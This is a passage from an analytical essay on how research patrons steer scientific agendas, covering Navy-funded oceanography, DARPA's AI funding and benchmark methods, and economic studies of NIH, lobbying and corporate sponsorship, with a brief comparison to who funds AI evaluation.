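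The Navy's needs advanced the physics of the ocean. Sonar works badly in the thermocline, a layer where the water temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy paid oceanographers to study this layer. The work led to a major model of how the deep ocean circulates, named after Henry Stommel and Arnold Arons. In a 2023 review with the same title as the book, *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge stress that the Navy did more than fund an existing topic, because its practical problem drew oceanographers' attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone had ignored.

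The deep-diving submersible *Alvin* has a similar history. Oreskes shows that the Navy wanted it for underwater warfare and for salvaging things lost at sea. In the popular version, scientists built it to look for hot springs on the sea floor and found whole communities of animals living there without sunlight. But oceanographers could not use it for basic research during its first three years and showed no interest in doing so. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* points out that the springs were discovered later, after other funders had stepped in. The Navy therefore deserves less credit for the research question that made *Alvin* famous than for the vessel.

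Marine biology was the field most neglected under military patronage. The Navy's submarines and sonar added noise to the ocean, but for decades oceanographers who knew a great deal about how sound travels through water learned almost nothing about how it affects whales. Oreskes calls the subject "a domain of ignorance". The gap became embarrassing in the 1990s, when physical oceanographers proposed to track ocean warming by sending loud pulses through the water and timing their arrival, since temperature changes the speed of sound. Biologists and members of the public objected that the pulses might harm marine mammals. The objection surprised the oceanographers, who had few professional ties to biologists and could not produce credible evidence to answer it. Public pressure then forced them to study the effects on marine mammals first.

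This risk was neglected by the standard of what an informed public would choose, and members of the public said so as soon as they learned of the experiment. The Navy also had an obvious interest in not studying it. Watkins and Ohnesorge note that the neglect of marine biology discouraged research into the damage the Navy's own technology was doing. Oceanographers had one patron, and the topic did not fit its mission, so the Navy did not need to forbid such research.

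The Navy was probably not the only cause. Whales are hard to study whoever funds the work, and physicists and biologists often know little of one another's work. Without the Navy, there might also have been no large American programme of deep-sea research, and then nobody would have studied the effects of underwater sound either. Woods Hole offers more direct evidence of a shift because it existed before the Navy began funding it. Some of its scientists rebelled against what they saw as the Navy's excessive influence on its priorities and a drift away from the basic science it was founded to do. They were there to see any change in direction, though they may have exaggerated its size.

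Oreskes also argues that Navy patronage made most oceanographers slower to pay attention to climate change, though a few noticed it early. That claim is harder to check, because one would have to know when independently funded oceanographers would have noticed it.

### Secrecy

The Navy classified much of the data it paid for, and only American citizens could get clearance to see it. In Oreskes's account, this secrecy held back acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, because oceanographers with relevant data could not discuss them with the geologists debating it. Some people who mapped the sea floor got round the rules by publishing deliberately coarse versions of their maps.

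A scientist whose grant proposal fails knows what has not been done and can try another funder, but a scientist without clearance may not know that classified data exist. Oreskes writes that important questions can then go "not merely unanswered but also unaddressed". Some oceanographers recognized this problem at the time and proposed ways to weigh the scientific benefits of releasing data against the military benefits of secrecy.

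### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers mostly accept Oreskes's account but object to peripheral points. The review in Issues in Science and Technology notes that the book lacks the Navy's own view of the relationship, which matters because it is hard to judge who was using whom from one side's papers. It also suggests a comparison with private sponsors and questions whether anyone can separate disinterested advice from biased advice as precisely as Oreskes tries to. Prescod-Weinstein (2022), in *Even underwater, money talks*, complains of the book's length and draws a somewhat different lesson from it, that forceful and well-connected individuals could decide how and when military money produced particular science.

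Watkins and Ohnesorge raise a general problem for historians. Oreskes finds that oceanographers often described work that had begun with a military purpose as if curiosity alone had led to it. They did this more often than they "painted their projects blue", the common story in which they dressed up pure science as useful to the Navy. Some may have wanted to look trustworthy, and some may have deceived themselves. Others shared the Navy's anti-communism and took its priorities for granted. The cheerful memories of Dicke's group deserve some caution for the same reasons.

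### Telling redirection from growth

The simplest way to tell whether a new patron has redirected a field or only enlarged it is to count people and projects as well as their shares of the field. General relativity in the United States had what physicists call a golden age in these years, but Hubert Goenner suggests in *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016) that this may have only reflected the general growth of physics after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

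Dates also help show whether military funding redirected research. Harvard's physicists chose nuclear physics before the postwar contracts, which suggests the contracts did not redirect them, whereas oceanographers took an interest in *Alvin* only after the Navy had built it. Dates are weaker evidence when researchers can anticipate the funding, as Kemble probably could.

Kaiser has made the most careful comparison across places. In the 1930s Caltech's oral examinations asked physics students about the role of the observer in quantum mechanics. By the 1950s students were advising one another to memorise stock problems, though the puzzles about quantum mechanics remained unsolved and physicists outside the United States went on working on them. Kaiser found no correlation between how departments taught quantum mechanics and the kinds of employer their graduates went to. This result does not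 support the explanation suggested by Forman's thesis, that military patrons had no use for philosophy.

Class size explained more. In the mid-1950s, the graduate courses Kaiser calls philosophical had about 13 students on average and devoted about 13% of their material to interpretation. The "pragmatic" courses had about 39 students and devoted less than 3% to it. The difference in content follows partly from how the courses were labelled, so the threefold difference in enrolment is the stronger evidence. Canada and Britain had a similar rush of students and used similar textbooks. In western Europe, where classes stayed small, textbooks kept their long sections on philosophy.

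This comparison is less damaging to Forman than it first appears, because comparing departments cannot reveal an effect of military money when nearly all of them depend on it. The government also helped fill the classrooms. It paid for veterans to study after the war, and after Sputnik the National Defense Education Act of 1958 funded 7,000 graduate fellowships in four years, with all its aid restricted to fields that Congress considered useful for defence. At Berkeley in the mid-1950s, a committee thought a physicist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory would be of little value to the department, because such work could not readily supply thesis topics for its many students. By paying for students, a patron can thus cause a line of research to be neglected without having any opinion on it. Kaiser criticises Forman for "dollar determinism", by which he means that Forman leaves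 out the institutions through which money acts.

Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, likewise conclude from later scholarship that military patronage made much research possible without determining its outcome. One of their examples, a military-funded study of Soviet refugees, found the Soviet system more stable and popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence against result bias but no evidence against agenda capture, since the military had still paid scholars to study the Soviet Union rather than some other country.

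Another test of a patron's influence is whether a field's topics change when the patron leaves. After the Cold War, oceanographers turned towards the environment as they looked for new money. If the Navy had only enlarged oceanography, the field should have shrunk but kept roughly the same mix of topics. The evidence from physics is less clear. The job market for physicists collapsed around 1970, and in 1971 the American Institute of Physics' placement service had 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. The next year Stanford started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics". The seminar could be a result of either the military's weakening ties to universities or falling enrolments, since both happened in the same period.

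None of these tests quite meets the standard in premise 1, because too few physicists or oceanographers in postwar America worked outside the military funding system to form a comparison group. Oceanography still supports the premise fairly well, because the neglected question, the patron's lack of interest in it and the later change of topics fit together. Physics supports it only in some branches.

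### How far the comparison with AI goes

Two of the mechanisms recur in AI evaluation. The Navy made the noise and paid the scientists best equipped to study its effects, much as frontier developers pay for many of the tests of their own models. The Navy also decided who could see the data, as developers decide what an outside evaluator may see.

Many of the philanthropies and government institutes that fund AI evaluation, however, do so because they fear what AI may do, whereas the Navy had no reason to look for harm to whales. If these funders neglect a risk, the more likely reason is that they think another is worse.

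Working without the main patron can also cost less in AI research than it did in oceanography. Nobody could study the deep ocean without a ship, and for decades the Navy paid for the ships. A university group can survey chatbot users for a few thousand dollars in payments to participants, without any developer's permission. When a cheap and accessible question about AI goes unstudied, researchers cannot say, as oceanographers could, that they needed the patron's resources. The neglect may have as much to do with what researchers find interesting as with who pays them.

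## DARPA and the measurement of progress in computing and AI

The Navy influenced what oceanographers studied but mostly left them to judge one another's work. In computing, DARPA eventually took over much of the judging as well. The Department of Defense set it up as the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after Sputnik, and renamed it DARPA in 1972. From the 1960s to the 1990s it paid for most American research on artificial intelligence. For about 25 years it gave large sums to a few laboratories and hardly measured what they achieved. In the mid-1980s it began to set tasks, supply data and have a neutral body score the results. AI researchers still compare their systems in much the same way.

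### Large grants to a few laboratories

AI's first patrons were varied and mostly small. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which historians usually treat as the start of the field. The Air Force and the Navy paid for early work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and IBM was enthusiastic until about 1960. ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which opened in 1962, changed the scale of the research, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing.

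J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, wanted people to share computers and work with them directly. The office gave Project MAC at MIT $25 million between 1963 and 1970, and justified it to the military as research on command and control. About a third of the project's annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford became the other main centres. The office did not use peer review, and a programme manager with an idea had to persuade only two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA.

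Project MAC let 30 people across the MIT campus use one computer at the same time. Researchers from Bell Laboratories, frustrated by the complexity of the project's second system, later wrote the Unix operating system, and two students who had worked on the project came up with the spreadsheet. At Stanford, ARPA helped pay for DENDRAL, a program that rivalled expert chemists at working out the structure of some molecules. The National Research Council credits ARPA with creating AI as an academic discipline. The council's account relies partly on interviews with leaders of the AI centres, who had benefited from ARPA's funding, but no other funder of AI was offering comparable sums.

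Researchers who worked alone got little from ARPA. Robert Taylor, who later ran the office, could not remember ever funding an individual's work, and thought such people could find money elsewhere. Unlike the National Science Foundation, ARPA had no duty to spread its grants around the country. Young graduates of ARPA-funded programs usually could not continue the same research at other universities, although the National Research Council thinks this had the useful side effect of carrying ARPA's techniques into civilian work.

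Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, quote Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work on DENDRAL, describing an "in" group and an "out" group. Students of Newell, Simon or one of a few other leaders belonged to the "in" group. Feigenbaum also remembered meetings at which 20 or 30 funded researchers helped ARPA plan its next year or two of projects. It is therefore hard to say whether ARPA captured the agenda of AI or the leading AI researchers captured ARPA's, though the difference would have mattered little to researchers outside the group.

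It is also unclear how well ARPA could judge the work it funded. The National Research Council praises its programme managers as technically trained people who knew their fields. Koch and Peterson are less flattering. Drawing on Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned, they report that grantees kept a "code of silence" about one another's failings and that managers judged progress partly by how nervous a speaker looked. Both accounts could be right, since even an expert may struggle to tell from a presentation whether a system works outside the laboratory.

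### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment, which ended the Air Force's support for gravitation research, also affected computing. Congress passed it amid protests over Vietnam and worry about military influence on universities. It required military-funded research to have a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress soon dropped the rule, but the rule made researchers and managers show what the military would get for its money.

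Some of the response to the amendment was only paperwork. Feigenbaum recalled that AI researchers knew almost nothing about the military and wrote such poor justifications that ARPA's staff began writing them instead. The staff attached their own wording to the copies that went to ARPA's front office, and students later obtained it through freedom-of-information requests. If everyone had responded this way, the amendment would have changed the proposals but not the research.

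The choice of projects did change. The Defense Department distinguishes basic research, which it labels 6.1, from "exploratory development", or 6.2. Licklider's old office had classed all its computing research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget went to exploratory development, and some of the basic research moved to the National Science Foundation. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line and formal subprogrammes. Managers asked for interim reports and tangible results.

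MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon kept most of their DARPA funding. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate laboratory that had built the robot Shakey, fared worse. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for a British research council and criticised robotics especially harshly. An American panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics.

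The amendment's effect is hard to isolate because Roberts became director in the same year, the war was squeezing the Pentagon's research budget, and Lighthill's report soon gave DARPA another reason to be cautious. Together these pressures moved AI towards applications, though the largest centres were prestigious enough to adapt without losing much.

### Numerical targets for speech

Roberts also began an early experiment in setting numerical goals for AI. In 1971 he started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory group that included Newell and Licklider recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room on a restricted subject. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and gave the main contracts to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln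 Laboratory and two companies.

The best system was Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, first demonstrated in September 1976. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a 1977 paper by Reddy, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon work, compared Harpy with the original targets.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
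| Speed | A few times slower than speech, on a very fast computer | About ten times faster than the target |

Harpy stored every sentence its grammar allowed as a path through a network. As it processed the sounds, it dropped all but the most promising paths, which saved a great deal of computing. But it could recognise only the sentences its designers had allowed for.

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Others, including some DARPA managers, thought it had failed. The organisers had not settled the details of testing at the start, and a joint system by SRI and one of the companies was never tested. Later descriptions of the goals also differ. Reddy writes of "many speakers", while the National Research Council writes of a limited number. DARPA ended the programme without funding the five-year sequel that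 Roberts had intended.

The targets were also a poor guide to which ideas would last. Carnegie Mellon's other late system, Hearsay-II, used the same grammar as Harpy but got the meaning wrong in 16% of sentences and ran up to 20 times slower. Its separate modules posted their guesses to a shared "blackboard", a design chosen partly to handle sentences outside a fixed grammar. The National Research Council calls that design a significant advance in AI.

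A third system, Dragon, used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states and estimate the most probable sequence from the sounds. It was more accurate than Carnegie Mellon's first system but five to ten times slower. According to the thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy kept a network like Dragon's but left out the probabilities of moving between states. A patron judging by the 1971 targets would have had little reason to return to Dragon. Yet probabilistic methods later became dominant in the field, and the leading dictation software of the late 1990s descended from Dragon.

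Some work on speech continued after DARPA withdrew. In the proceedings of NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), the Navy's Mike Curran counted more than a dozen government agencies supporting voice technology, but he also saw money moving from basic research to advanced development.

IBM provides a rough version of the comparison premise 1 requires. From 1972, Fred Jelinek led a group there that worked on general dictation with the company's own money. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, Liberman recalls that most other American companies and academics in the following decade either worked on much narrower problems, such as recognising isolated words, or stayed out of the field. This fits the premise, but it is only one group, and Liberman blames the retreat mainly on a 1969 attack on speech research, before DARPA's programme began.

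### How the common task method works

John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive, complained that speech researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce had already chaired the committee that persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Jelinek's group answered his complaint by comparing algorithms on the same data with a fixed, automatic measure. Charles Wayne brought this approach to a new DARPA speech programme in 1986. Koch and Peterson credit another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with proposing the competition a year earlier.

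A round of the common task method has five steps:

1. The patron chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. Every team receives the same data for building its system, while the organisers hold back other recordings for the test.
3. The organisers fix one automatic score before the test.
4. A neutral body runs the test. For speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.
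5. The teams compare results, explain their methods and prepare for the next round, usually within a year.

The usual score for transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "the aircraft is not armed", a system that drops "the" has made one error in five words, or 20%. A system that drops "not" gets the same score, although it has reversed the meaning. The earlier programme had counted errors of meaning, but counting words takes less work and leaves less room for dispute.

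Liberman thinks DARPA adopted the method mainly to reassure sceptics that nobody was fooling them again. Church and Hestness go further in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), saying that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Church, who was a graduate student in the field in the late 1970s, remembers that evaluation was then "not a thing". The National Research Council adds that after the quarrel over Harpy, DARPA's managers and the researchers they funded wanted to agree on the rules in advance.

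Church and Hestness's claim is probably too strong, because DARPA had resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984 under Strategic Computing, a different kind of programme. DARPA had announced it in 1983 as a ten-year, $1 billion effort, and it relied on promised applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, centred the pitch to Congress on three military systems because the underlying research plan was not considered sellable. Contractors then had trouble meeting the milestones.

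Strategic Computing made AI research larger and more applied. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and DARPA supplied 73% of the money in 1984 and 68% in 1988. Basic research fell from 42% of the total to 31%, but spending on it nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, so its falling share does not show that applied work crowded it out.

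### What the scores changed

According to Koch and Peterson, a hidden Markov model from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon in the first contest, in 1987. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. However, Reddy says in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, a 1989 summary, that the university had pursued both approaches and had demonstrated Sphinx, a successful statistical system, in 1987. The contests probably sped up a shift to statistical methods that had already begun.

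Many able people in the field had ruled out statistics altogether. In the late 1970s Church was writing a thesis at MIT on speech recognition, using a grammar without probabilities. When Liberman suggested adding some, Church quoted a professor there, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that his statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later Moore was meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's speech and language meetings. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", and a theoretical argument might never have changed their minds.

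Many researchers disliked the constant testing at first and said it felt like going back to kindergarten. But the testing gave newcomers a clear problem and the data to work on it. Groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part alongside DARPA's contractors. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which began in 1992, supplied shared recordings and texts because a lack of them had been holding the field back, according to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

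DARPA extended the method to machine translation and other language problems. According to NIST's *Past Projects*, in a later programme called GALE, NIST ran yearly tests that counted how many edits a translation needed before it was fluent and accurate. Liberman argues that speech recognition and translation became usable through a great many small improvements, without any major breakthrough. An impatient funder might have missed most of them. Regular scores let DARPA's managers show steady progress and maintain funding for decades, even before there was a popular product.

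Systems built on hand-written rules lost out, as did the view that engineers should wait for linguists to explain language first. The National Research Council notes that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, and that this "may also have narrowed the scope of approaches". Researchers still knew the older ideas, though, and the Council adds that some later went back to grammar and meaning to improve the statistical systems.

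### The monoculture argument

A task with shared data, a fixed score and a public ranking is now called a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that DARPA had the authority and the money to make benchmarking the norm in AI. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking eventually turned AI into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that pursues one method and judges it by one value, accuracy.

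They argue that once leading conferences came to expect record scores, the safest career choice was to improve slightly on the current best method. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin, and researchers learned that larger networks and more data would reliably raise scores. Technology companies had the most data and computing power, so they replaced government as the field's main patrons, and had little reason to explore riskier ideas. In their account, qualities that the benchmarks did not score, such as whether anyone could explain a system's decisions or how much data it needed, came to matter less.

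Koch and Peterson base this on 45 interviews, archives and a count of methods in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning (the use of large neural networks) rose sharply from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises this by saying that the other methods "rapidly faded away". Their share of the field did shrink rapidly but, on this evidence, the amount of work on them did not. The count also cannot show what would have happened to the older methods if deep learning had not attracted so many new researchers.

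The timing also fits the argument poorly. Benchmark contests began in 1987, and several quite different methods took turns leading over the next 25 years. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and explain that reviewers and theorists still rewarded qualities other than benchmark performance, while computers were too weak for neural networks to pull ahead. On their account, then, benchmarks produced a monoculture only in combination with cheap graphics processors, huge datasets and company money. DARPA started the practice but was not the cause of much of what followed.

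Defenders of benchmarks reply that shared scores protect unpopular ideas. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took striking results on a well-understood benchmark to change minds. Many experts had also looked down on hidden Markov models, which had won in the same way, by doing better on a test those experts accepted. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks a mistake, since researchers reused public test data in ways that statisticians warn against, and says that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

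This reply depends on the scores being reliable, and often they are not. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should be organised around ideas, cites evidence that the ranking of methods can depend on which test set researchers pick, and that chance variation between runs can exceed the reported gains. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, add that benchmark datasets are often built through arbitrary processes that capture the intended task poorly. A small lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, and researchers who choose methods on that basis may be responding to noise.

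Even so, the defenders of benchmarks have the stronger argument about methods. Benchmarks overturned the consensus on at least two important occasions, and Koch and Peterson themselves credit benchmarks with much of AI's progress. Koch and Peterson are more persuasive about the qualities that nobody scored. They support their claim of agenda capture with testimony but little measurement. They describe DARPA choosing the problems and dividing them into tasks, but they counted papers by method, so their figures cannot show whether the range of problems narrowed.

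### What a patron can see through a score

A funder that requires systems to be scored can tell a working system from a staged one. NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* repeats an old joke that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from a rigged demo. DARPA's early managers, who watched speakers for signs of nerves, had little protection against rigged demos. Their successors could use scores to compare teams fairly and track progress too gradual to notice in a single year.

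Scores are much worse at identifying ideas ahead of their time. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was nearly identical in design to one from 1989, but the earlier researchers lacked the processors and data to make it large. A patron who funded only the leading methods of the early 2000s would have dropped neural networks. The National Research Council says that the benefits of research may stay hidden until another technology catches up, and that projects that miss their goals can still teach something useful, as Hearsay-II did.

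A score also measures performance only on the tasks that the patron set. American government sponsors mostly wanted translation into English, to learn what the rest of the world was saying. Microsoft had more use for translation out of English, because it wanted to sell its products abroad. A researcher's results on the government's test could improve every year without anyone learning how well a computer translated English into Arabic. Similarly, a test of whether an AI model helps people make weapons does not measure whether its users are becoming dependent on it.

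## Causal evidence that money moves research topics

We can't observe how American oceanography would have developed without the Navy, so economists have looked for cases where a patron changed its priorities for some researchers but not for others, which is the test set out in premise 1. One such case came in 2001, when President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. The restriction did not apply to scientists abroad, so Furman and colleagues compared how often American and foreign scientists published on the subject before and after it. As the economist Kyle Myers recounts in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (2016), the Americans fell behind by roughly 30–40%, then caught up in later years, largely by working with foreign partners.

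Few cases are as clear as this one. Myers contrasts it with President Obama's BRAIN Initiative, which involved so many agencies, companies and diseases that it is hard to say which fields it affected or how they would have developed without it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Most NIH applicants enter open competitions, where they can propose almost anything. The NIH also issues funding calls, each with its own money set aside. A computer program scored how closely each call resembled each scientist's earlier publications. According to the paper's online appendix, this produced 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, drawn from about 140,000 potential applicants.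 On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call.

Myers modelled that chance roughly as follows:

chance of applying = *a* + *b* × similarity + *c* × money on offer − *d* × expected number of rivals

The ratio of *b* to *c* measures the price of changing topic, meaning how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity. The model includes rivals because a large sum attracts many applicants, and leaving rivals out would make scientists seem to care less about money than they do.

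Getting a scientist to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their current work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. Myers estimated the cost at an extra $1 million a year in a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is not a large change of topic. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV.

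Funding calls therefore mostly attract people who already do similar work. But the scientists who win funding do change direction, and Myers (2024) reports in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* that the change persists.

The main weakness is that the NIH does not choose the topics of its calls at random. Staff told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in the portfolio, and those gaps are likely to be topics that scientists find unattractive. Some of the extra money may therefore compensate scientists for a dull or risky topic rather than for moving away from their earlier work, in which case the estimate exaggerates the cost of moving. The method also compares each call with a scientist's earlier publications, so it cannot estimate how much money it would take to influence a student who has not yet published.

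Researchers disagree about whether paying scientists to change topics is worthwhile. Myers finds that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that a shift towards targeted funding could lead to research with less impact, and supports giving the money to people who already work on the topic. That approach suits a patron who wants good papers soon, but it doesn't help a topic that hardly anyone works on.

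### Lobbying for rare diseases

Congress funds the NIH, so outsiders can try to influence the agency's priorities through politicians. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied patient groups that lobby for research on rare diseases. Their data covered 955 diseases from 1998 to 2008, according to NYU Stern, Hegde's business school. To isolate the effect of lobbying, they used a change in lobbying regulations and traced the groups' contributions to politicians.

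Lobbying influences the NIH indirectly. After being lobbied, members of Congress use "soft earmarks" in spending bills to ask the NIH to study a disease without ordering it to. The diseases they name often appear in the NIH's funding calls and grants. Hegde told the Wall Street Journal that the NIH "has to pay attention" to what the people who set its budget want. *Nature*, in an excerpt that NYU Stern reproduces, reported that the effect was 3–15% more new funding for rare-disease programmes each year.

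NIH staff can dilute a request from Congress for research on a specific subject by broadening the topic. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH issued a call for research on many dangerous bacteria and viruses.

The 3–15% estimate may be too high. Myers notes that lobbying is more common for diseases that cause more suffering and offer better scientific opportunities, and the NIH might have funded more work on some of those diseases anyway. Judged by expected harm, part of the shift could even be an improvement. The study also measures where the money went, not what scientists did next. Because scientists are reluctant to change topics, much of the money may have gone to people who were already studying the disease.

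### When private money replaces public money

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when researchers lose one funder and turn to another. It studied people who relied on 61 federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. The comparison group relied on 210 programmes that had no such drop. The sample had about 18,000 people at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, including 1,300 in the affected programmes.

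Those 1,300 researchers lost about 14% of their total funding. In fields where companies and other private funders were already active, private money rose by 29%, which made up for part of the loss. They published about 15% less, and the missing papers were mostly basic research and highly cited work. Their chance of being named on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, though the average across the whole sample was only 0.23%. When a private company owned a researcher's patent, it had also funded that researcher in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

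Less money alone would be unlikely to lead to more patents, so Babina and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the change of funder. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise what they find, whereas company contracts tend to give the company the rights. But the researchers' funding fell at the same time as its source changed, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Its publication data cover only biomedical journals.

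The study's larger limitation as evidence of agenda capture is that it measures types of output rather than topics. A chemist could keep working on the same molecule and patent the result instead of publishing it. The loss of basic papers is only indirect evidence that the research questions changed too.

### What companies choose to sponsor

In 2018, Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero reviewed the 36 empirical studies they could find on how corporate sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored and other research, and showed that companies favour questions about products, processes or activities they can sell. Seven others used internal company documents, and ten used surveys or interviews of researchers. The University of Sydney (2018), where the team worked, says the pattern recurred across industries, including tobacco, pharmaceuticals, food and mining.

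Fabbri gave two examples in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Medical companies tend to pay for research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies tend to pay for research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products that contain those nutrients.

The finding that money moves research topics is separate from the better-known finding that it biases results. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with similar studies paid for by others, and found that the manufacturers' studies had more favourable results and conclusions. A doctor who knows this can discount a manufacturer's trial or look for an independent one, but neither precaution helps if the useful study would have been about diet and nobody has run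 it.

Cambridge University Press' *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* reviews a broad range of evidence, but that evidence is weaker on causation than the other studies. The review concedes that it may be "self-evident" that food companies sponsor research that suits them. Most of the 36 studies cannot show whether sponsorship drew researchers away from other topics, because they compare sponsored and unsponsored research at a single point in time. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, since some describe plans to reshape whole fields around topics that supported a company's legal or political position.

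### Redirecting scientists or replacing them

If it costs $1 million a year to get an established scientist to change topic slightly, a patron may do better to influence who enters the field and who stays in it. At that price, $10 million a year would redirect ten people. If we assume a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year, the same money would support 100 students with no earlier topic to give up. The students would still need supervisors, who have topics of their own, so the patron would have to choose laboratories as well as students. The patron could shape research this way without corrupting anyone, by selecting whose careers to support instead of which contracts to award.

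The most direct evidence comes from the end of the military patronage that Forman and Kevles debated. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the years after 1970, when the Defense Department cut its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. The affected fields trained fewer PhDs and produced less research, and the funding never fully recovered. The study shows that a patron's departure can shrink a field by causing early-career scientists to leave. It gives less evidence on whether those who stayed changed their research questions.

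Even short gaps in funding can push people out of American laboratories. In a preliminary draft, *The Effect of Funding Delays on the Research Workforce*, Cheng, Perlman and colleagues (2022) used tax records to follow people in laboratories whose main NIH grant lapsed for more than 30 days. In laboratories with few other grants, the lapse raised the chance that an employee no longer worked in the United States by 2.5 percentage points. The effects were strongest among postdocs and graduate students. In March 2025, during a period of federal cuts and disruption, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in American biomedical laboratories. In *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, Agarwal reports that many were reconsidering an academic career, though the survey measured intentions and some will stay.

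Money is slow to draw new scientists into medical research, because training them takes years. Congress doubled the NIH's budget over six years from 1998. Freeman and Van Reenen warned that such a surge draws in people who cannot find enough funding once it ends.

Two studies from 2026 complicate the idea that established scientists rarely change topics. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studied economists after early 2025, when news reports revealed that American agencies were screening grants for words such as "women" and "climate crisis". It used 28,081 working papers, which economists post soon after writing them, to compare universities that depend heavily on federal money with those that depend on it less. The share of papers that used a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities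 relative to the others. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of those subjects, so economists were changing their topics and not just their wording.

The fall also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains it better than cancelled grants do. The estimate is fairly fragile, since it shrinks to 1.2 points and loses statistical significance when they classify each author by that author's university rather than by the whole team's universities. It could also be too low, because economists at the less dependent universities may have become more cautious too.

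The other study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), followed American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists had more trouble getting funding and were more likely to change topics. Those who changed topics lost less federal money than those who did not. However, the scientists chose whether to switch, and those who did may already have been better at raising money.

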